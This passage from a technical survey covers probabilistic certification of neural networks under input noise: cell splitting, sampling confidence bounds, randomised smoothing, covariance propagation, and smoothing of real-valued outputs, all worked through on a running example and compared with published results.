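A ReLU is harder to handle because its kink has no such simple rule and makes the integral converge more slowly. For a Gaussian of variance 1, ψ has size e^(−t²/2), so frequencies above 6 contribute practically nothing. In the running example, the output's density jumps from 0 to 0.484 at zero, so ψ shrinks only like 0.484/t. Stopping the integral at frequency T can leave an error of up to about 0.154/T, so guaranteeing three decimal places requires integrating up to about T = 154. The result is a certificate only if the program bounds both this error and the error from evaluating the integral numerically. The hull experiments did not include this method.

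*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) also lists the Fourier transform as a way to summarise a distribution as it passes through a network. Another of its proposals is to group the inputs into clusters and run the network only on the centre of each. This resembles cell splitting but gives no guarantee for the other inputs in a cluster. In the running example, the centre of the inputs between 2 and 4 is 2.51, where the output is allowed. Treating these inputs as one cluster would therefore miss the forbidden inputs between 3 and 4, which account for nearly all of the failure probability.

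### How the number of cells grows

For a network with L layers of at most n neurons and d inputs, the number of polytopes can grow like n^(dL). This formula correctly gives 2¹ = 2 for the running example. It gives about 3 million for the Iris network with two inputs and about 10⁵¹ for an ACAS Xu network. Trained networks may have far fewer polytopes, but this exponential growth is why Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks with at most three uncertain inputs.

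The number of boxes depends less directly on the number of neurons. Suppose the boundary between allowed and forbidden inputs runs through the bulk of the noise distribution, and the undecided boxes along it have sides of length h. With d inputs, the total probability mass of these boxes is proportional to h, and their number to 1/h^(d−1). Halving the undecided mass therefore multiplies their number by 2^(d−1), which is 1 for one input, 16 for five and 256 for nine.

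The ACAS Xu results fit this fairly well. With five inputs, sixty times as many cells should reduce the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4) = 2.8. Between one minute and one hour, the gaps in the table above shrank by factors of 2.6, 7.4 and 2.6. The hull method has the same difficulty. On network 2-2, it stopped only when every undecided hull had a mass below 0.00001. The undecided mass still totaled 0.0675, so at least 6,750 hulls remained.

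The bounds are already much weaker at nine inputs. The hull experiments include a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 neurons. Across four combinations of network and safety property, the undecided mass was between 0.08 and 0.65, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. The hull method took only 13 to 34 seconds with parallel processing, but it ignored hulls with a mass below 0.001, and tightening the bounds further would need many more cells.

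Boetius and colleagues tested the limits of their algorithm on census data, checking whether networks that predict income treat men and women similarly. The inputs are discrete, so small problems can also be solved by trying every combination, which was faster than the algorithm for up to three inputs. The algorithm solved problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight inputs, which have 2.4 billion combinations. With four inputs, the running time barely changed between networks of 10 and 10,000 neurons. But the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and probably had equally simple boundaries. A large network with a complicated boundary would need more cells.

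This kind of splitting is infeasible for images, because cutting each pixel of a 784-pixel digit just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

### Very small probabilities

A rare failure need not be hard to certify if the boundary lies far out in the tail, because the cells along it have little mass and the main task is to prove that the large cells near the mean are allowed. In the running example with a threshold of 8, cuts at 0, ±1, ±2, ±4 and ±8 are enough to decide every cell and give the exact probability, 1.3 × 10⁻¹². The best earlier certificate at this threshold, from Gaussian concentration, was 7 × 10⁻¹¹. But a method restricted to a fixed box can't certify a failure probability below the mass outside the box, which is 0.0027 for the interval from −2 to 4. To certify 10⁻¹², the box would have to extend more than seven standard deviations on either side of the mean.

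With more inputs, the relative error is usually the problem. Of the three ACAS Xu networks in the table of Boetius and colleagues' bounds, network 4,9 had the rarest failures, and the difference between its upper and lower bounds shrank fastest. But after a minute its lower bound was still zero, so the algorithm had not yet proved that the network could fail. After an hour, its upper bound was still 3.6 times its lower bound, compared with 1.6 and 1.3 times for the other two networks.

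Rounding errors also matter at this scale. In double precision, subtracting the allowed mass from 1 can introduce an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ at every step. Over a million cells, this could add up to 10⁻¹⁰, far larger than the probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² in the example. Adding up the forbidden and undecided masses instead avoids most of this error, but a strict certificate must also round every sum in the safe direction. Boetius and colleagues say that their algorithm could be extended to account for rounding, but they have not done so.

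## Sampling guarantees and randomised smoothing

Cell splitting becomes infeasible beyond about ten inputs, but random sampling works equally well for any number of inputs. We run the network on independent draws of the noise, count the forbidden outputs and use the count to compute an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. This is the simplest certificate for a noisy input, and it requires no access to the weights.

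### Confidence bounds from random samples

Suppose k of n runs give a forbidden output. Whatever the network computes, k follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and the unknown failure probability p. A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 takes as its upper limit the value of p at which a count of k or lower has probability α:

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n−i) = α,

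where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The true probability exceeds this limit with a chance of at most α. If k is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the limit is 1 − α^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/α)/n. With 100,000 runs, no failures and 99.9 per cent confidence, it is 0.000069.

This limit covers a single event, which we must choose before looking at the samples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers the whole distribution function F at once. Let F_n(y) be the fraction of sampled outputs at or below y. With confidence 1 − α, every y satisfies

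|F_n(y) − F(y)| ≤ √(ln(2/α)/(2n)).

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bases one of its certificates on this band. With 100,000 samples and 99.9 per cent confidence, the band is ±0.0062, regardless of network size or the number of inputs. Its full width of 0.0123 is close to the average gap of 0.013 that Kofnov and colleagues obtained on their Diabetes network with only one uncertain input, although their bounds hold with certainty.

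The table gives both upper limits for the running example with 100,000 samples, assuming the number of forbidden outputs equals its expected value (2,278, 3 and 0 for the three thresholds).

| Threshold | True probability | Clopper–Pearson, 99.9% | Band for all thresholds, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0228 | 0.0243 | 0.0289 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0062 |
| 8 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0062 |

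At a threshold of 3, the band and the limit for a single event are both far tighter than the 0.160 from Cantelli's inequality. In the tail, the band is much looser than the single-event limit because it allows the same error at every threshold.

Sampling can also certify a quantile, such as the 95th percentile of the error, θ, which Levene and Harris use to measure robustness. The chance that 59 independent draws all fall below θ is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so the largest of 59 sampled errors is an upper bound on θ with 95 per cent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent requires 135 draws. This bound does not limit how large the error can be in the 5 per cent of draws that may exceed θ. Marzari and colleagues point out that violations of their own sampled ranges could, in principle, be arbitrarily large.

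### Rare events and repeated queries

To certify that a failure probability is below p with 99.9 per cent confidence, we need about 6.9/p runs without a single failure. For one in a billion, that is 6.9 billion runs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports 15 seconds for 100,000 runs of a 110-layer image classifier on one graphics card, so 6.9 billion runs would take twelve days for a single input.

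Cleverer sampling can estimate the probability of rare events with fewer runs, but it does not automatically give a certificate. Cohen and colleagues considered one such method, by Webb and others, but decided against it because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. Cumulant propagation, which can beat sampling on random networks, also gives only an estimate. In the running example at a threshold of 8, Gaussian concentration gives a proven bound of 7 × 10⁻¹¹, about a million times lower than the best bound sampling can certify with 100,000 runs.

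If each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, up to 10 of 10,000 certificates will be wrong on average, and there may be no way to tell which. We can fix this by dividing α by 10,000, which raises the limit after 100,000 runs without failures only from 0.000069 to 0.00016. The computation is harder to avoid, because each new input needs its own 100,000 runs. At 15 seconds per image, 10,000 images take 42 hours.

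The number of runs must also be fixed in advance. Someone who keeps sampling until the limit drops below a target has more than one chance to reach it by luck, so the stated confidence no longer applies. Confidence sequences avoid this problem by using slightly wider limits that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

### From random noise to every small shift

Randomised smoothing uses sampled probabilities to certify a classifier against an attacker. Given a classifier f, Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier g. Its answer at x is the label that f is most likely to return for an input drawn from N(x, σ²I), which is x with independent noise of standard deviation σ added to each coordinate. If f returns label A with probability p > ½, then g returns A at every input closer to x than the certified radius

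R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function and distance is the ordinary Euclidean length. If we know separately that every other label has probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

The proof looks for the worst classifier consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point z is

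exp(δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Among all regions with probability p under the old noise, the one that loses the most probability is therefore the half-space that lies furthest back along δ. Every point outside it has a higher ratio than every point inside, so exchanging some of its mass for mass elsewhere can only raise the new probability. This half-space contains the points with δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p), and after the shift its probability is

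Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The lower bound on the probability of the predicted class stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified if we know only p, because f might be a half-space classifier that attains the bound exactly.

In the running example, let the label be "safe" if Y is at most 3. Under the noise, p is 0.977, so the radius is 2.0. The smoothed classifier changes its answer when the mean input reaches 3, so the radius is practically exact for shifts to the right. For shifts to the left, the answer doesn't change until the mean input reaches −3, a distance of 4, but p alone doesn't distinguish the two directions.

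### How the number of samples limits the radius

For a neural network, p has no closed form, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit by sampling. They first choose the network's most common label on a batch of 100 noisy inputs. They then use a second, independent batch of 100,000 to compute a 99.9 per cent lower confidence limit on that label's probability, and this limit replaces p in the formula for R. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the same two steps with the Clopper–Pearson limit. If the limit is one half or lower, the procedure abstains. In the running example, the expected count of 2,278 forbidden outputs gives a lower limit of 0.9757 and a radius of 1.97.

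Even if all n samples agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n), so no certificate can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower limit on p, 99.9% | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A classifier that returned the same label everywhere would have an infinite true radius, but 100,000 samples would certify a radius of only 3.81σ. Each tenfold increase in samples adds little to the certified radius because the tail of a Gaussian falls off quickly. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives 218,000, and 24 million for 5σ.

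A larger σ raises the cap on the certified radius but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of the test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. At radius 3 they needed σ = 1 and certified 12 per cent. A shift of length 1 can change one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet pictures.

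### The same probability, two different questions

Noise propagation models noise that is already present in the input, and aims to find the probability that the original network f fails. Randomised smoothing adds noise deliberately, and its certificate covers every small shift of the input, but only for the smoothed network g. Suppose the running example had an extra fault that made the output forbidden for inputs between 1.100 and 1.101. The noisy input would fall in this range with probability 0.0004, and the certified radius would fall only to 1.99. But f would still fail if the input shifted from 1 to 1.1005.

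Marzari and colleagues report certified sizes up to 2.26 times those of randomised smoothing, but two differences complicate the comparison. Their method certifies the original network and limits the change to each input pixel, while smoothing certifies a different classifier and limits the total length of the change.

Both questions nevertheless depend on the same quantity, the probability of an event under Gaussian noise. A bound on it for one purpose is useful for the other. If the failure probability at μ is at most q < ½, the half-space argument shows that at any mean input within a distance d it is at most

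Φ(d/σ − Φ⁻¹(1 − q)).

In the running example, P(Y > 3) is 0.0228 at mean 1, which guarantees that it is at most 0.067 for every mean between 0.5 and 1.5. The bound matches the true value at 1.5. A single sampled certificate can therefore cover a sensor whose average reading drifts a little, but not the next photograph, which usually lies many standard deviations away.

### Propagating covariances during training

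Smoothing works well only if f can still recognise heavily noised images, so developers usually train it on noisy images. The earlier method MACER also trains f to directly increase an estimate of the radius, which it computes by sampling for every training image. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) replaces this sampling with moment propagation.

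This method treats the scores as Gaussian, as linearisation does, and estimates p as Φ(m/s), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the difference between the correct label's score and the runner-up's. Substituting this into the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) gives σm/s, which is easy to differentiate. The training loss adds a penalty whenever this radius falls below a chosen target.

To keep the computation small, Zhen and colleagues use one covariance matrix for all the pixels in a layer and multiply it by 1 + r_max to allow for correlations between pixels. After a ReLU they use the exact formula for the mean and leave the covariance matrix unchanged. They also remove batch normalisation and replace max pooling with averages.

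The table gives the average certified radius over the test images, with wrong answers counted as zero.

| Data set and noise | Training on noisy images | MACER | Propagated covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.726 | 0.543 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.379 | 0.418 | 0.425 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.553 | 0.560 |
| Places365, σ = 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.597 |

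Zhen and colleagues' method trained about five times as fast as MACER on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on the larger data sets. They describe the loss in performance as marginal, but on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 the average radius was 25 per cent smaller. On ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the method performed slightly to moderately better than MACER.

The propagated covariance is not an upper bound for every network, although they call it one. It exceeded the sampled value in their measurements, by 5 per cent at the first layer and 70 per cent at the seventeenth, but the running example is a counterexample. Its pre-activations X and −X always add up to zero, so a covariance matrix that passes through the ReLUs unchanged gives the output a variance of 0 instead of 0.639. The estimated radius is then infinite, while the true radius is 2.0. The factor 1 + r_max can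 also be too small, because the result behind it covers only two correlated vectors. If the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 patch have pairwise correlations of 0.2, the variance of their sum is 2.6 times the uncorrelated value, but the factor is only 1.2.

These errors don't invalidate the table, because Zhen and colleagues use propagation only in training and then certify the finished classifier with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. A poor estimate of p during training can produce a worse classifier, but the sampled limit still gives a valid radius for that classifier.

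A probability estimate that is slightly too high gives a false certificate, and exact moments don't prevent this. A Gaussian with the exact mean and variance of the running example puts P(Y ≤ 3) at 0.989 instead of 0.977. This error of about 0.012 raises the radius from 2.0 to 2.29. An attacker could then shift the mean input by 2.1, within the claimed radius, and make a forbidden output more likely than a safe one. The effect is worse for probabilities close to 1, where Φ⁻¹ is steep. Replacing a true p of 0.99 with an estimate of 0.999 increases the radius by a third.

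### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, use propagation at certification. They linearise all but the last layer of the network at the clean image, which gives approximately Gaussian scores. They then approximate the label probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. They draw 100,000 samples from this distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. Finally, they count how often the leading label has the highest probability and apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to the count.

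The table gives their figures for the percentage of test images certified as correct at radii of 0, 0.5 and 1, all with σ = 0.5.

| Method | Noise in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | no | 8.4 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0 |
| Sampling | yes | 63.4 / 41.4 / 21.8 | 56.5 / 45.4 / 34.6 |
| Ensemble of networks (2022) | yes | 68.8 / 48.4 / 29.5 | 61.2 / 50.1 / 39.6 |
| UCAN (2025) | yes | 83.3 / 78.4 / 74.0 | 65.3 / 58.9 / 50.1 |
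| Lin and colleagues | no | 85.4 / 81.1 / 75.2 | 67.0 / 58.2 / 46.5 |

The method takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for sampling, and on a Raspberry Pi it reduced the time for one small network from 691 seconds to 1.4. But the table gives strong evidence against its certificates. At radius 0, an image counts as certified if the correct label has a probability above one half under the noise. Sampling with 100,000 noisy runs of the network would detect this almost every time the probability was above 0.51, yet it certified only 8.4 per cent of images for a network trained without noise. If both rows describe the same network, as the experimental set-up suggests, the new method certifies at least 77 per cent of the images that sampling did not.

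The confidence limit is correct for the Dirichlet distribution, but it is calculated by counting draws from that distribution, not the network's own noisy outputs. More draws reduce the sampling error but not the error from linearisation. For small covariances, the main theorem of Lin and colleagues bounds the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one that Gaussian scores would produce, up to an unspecified constant. It does not bound the distance from those Gaussian scores to the network's actual scores.

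The figures for UCAN are second-hand. The method uses asymmetric noise, meaning that the amount of noise differs between directions, so the certified region is not a ball and a comparison depends on how one converts it to a single radius.

Plain smoothing has changed less. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certifies 39.17 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, using a standard 110-layer network, σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples per image. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same task, the share falls to 23.95 per cent. The paper's alternative method, which filters the noisy inputs, certified fewer images on both sets (32.02 and 17.52 per cent). Even 10,000 samples are too many for some uses. *RRISE* (2026) trains a surrogate to infer the radius and compares it with sampling that uses as few as 500 samples. With 500 samples, the largest radius that sampling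 can certify at 99.9 per cent confidence is 2.2σ, even if the network gives every sample the same label.

### Real-valued outputs

Many networks return numbers, such as the coordinates of a box around a pedestrian, instead of labels. One can smooth these outputs by averaging them over the noise. If the output always lies between l and u, rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1 makes the half-space argument apply to the average. The worst case is then a function equal to u on one side of a plane and l on the other, so the bound becomes very loose when u − l is large. The bound is uninformative if the output has no upper limit.

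Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median output instead. Whether the output falls below a given level is a yes-or-no event, so the half-space argument limits how much the probability of that event can change. It follows that a shift of length up to d keeps the median between two percentiles of the unshifted output distribution, at the levels

Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ).

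In the running example, the median of Y is 1.05. For shifts of up to 0.5, the bounds on the median are the 31st and 69th percentiles of Y, which are 0.64 and 1.52. The median therefore stays between these values for every mean input from 0.5 to 1.5. Its true range over these inputs is 0.76 to 1.50. The same method works for any percentile and requires no bound on |x|.

Chiang and colleagues sort the sampled outputs and use binomial probabilities to pick one that lies beyond the required percentile with the desired confidence. They applied this to existing object detectors, such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, without retraining them. A detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so they first sort the boxes and group them by label or position. Otherwise, the same coordinate could refer to a dog in one noisy run and a car in the next. They also put a denoising network in front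 of the detector. The denoiser counts as part of f, so the guarantee still holds, and it makes the outputs agree more closely across noisy runs, which narrows the certified range.

Kumar and colleagues still bound the average output, but they use the output's whole distribution to do it. Their output is the score between 0 and 1 that a classifier assigns to its chosen label, and they certify that the average score stays above some level. Suppose the score is 0.55 for every noisy input. If we know only the average, the worst case is a score of 1 on a half-space of probability 0.55 and 0 elsewhere, so the average could fall to 0.5 when the input shifts by only 0.13σ. If we knew the full distribution, we would know that the score is practically constant.

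The bound adds up the probabilities of exceeding many score levels, so the estimates of these probabilities must all hold at once. The score distribution is therefore estimated from samples using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band. With 100,000 samples, the band still allows 0.62 per cent of the noisy inputs to have a score of 0. The average score is then guaranteed, with 99.9 per cent confidence, to stay above 0.5 for shifts of up to 1.17σ, which is nine times the radius obtained from the average score alone.
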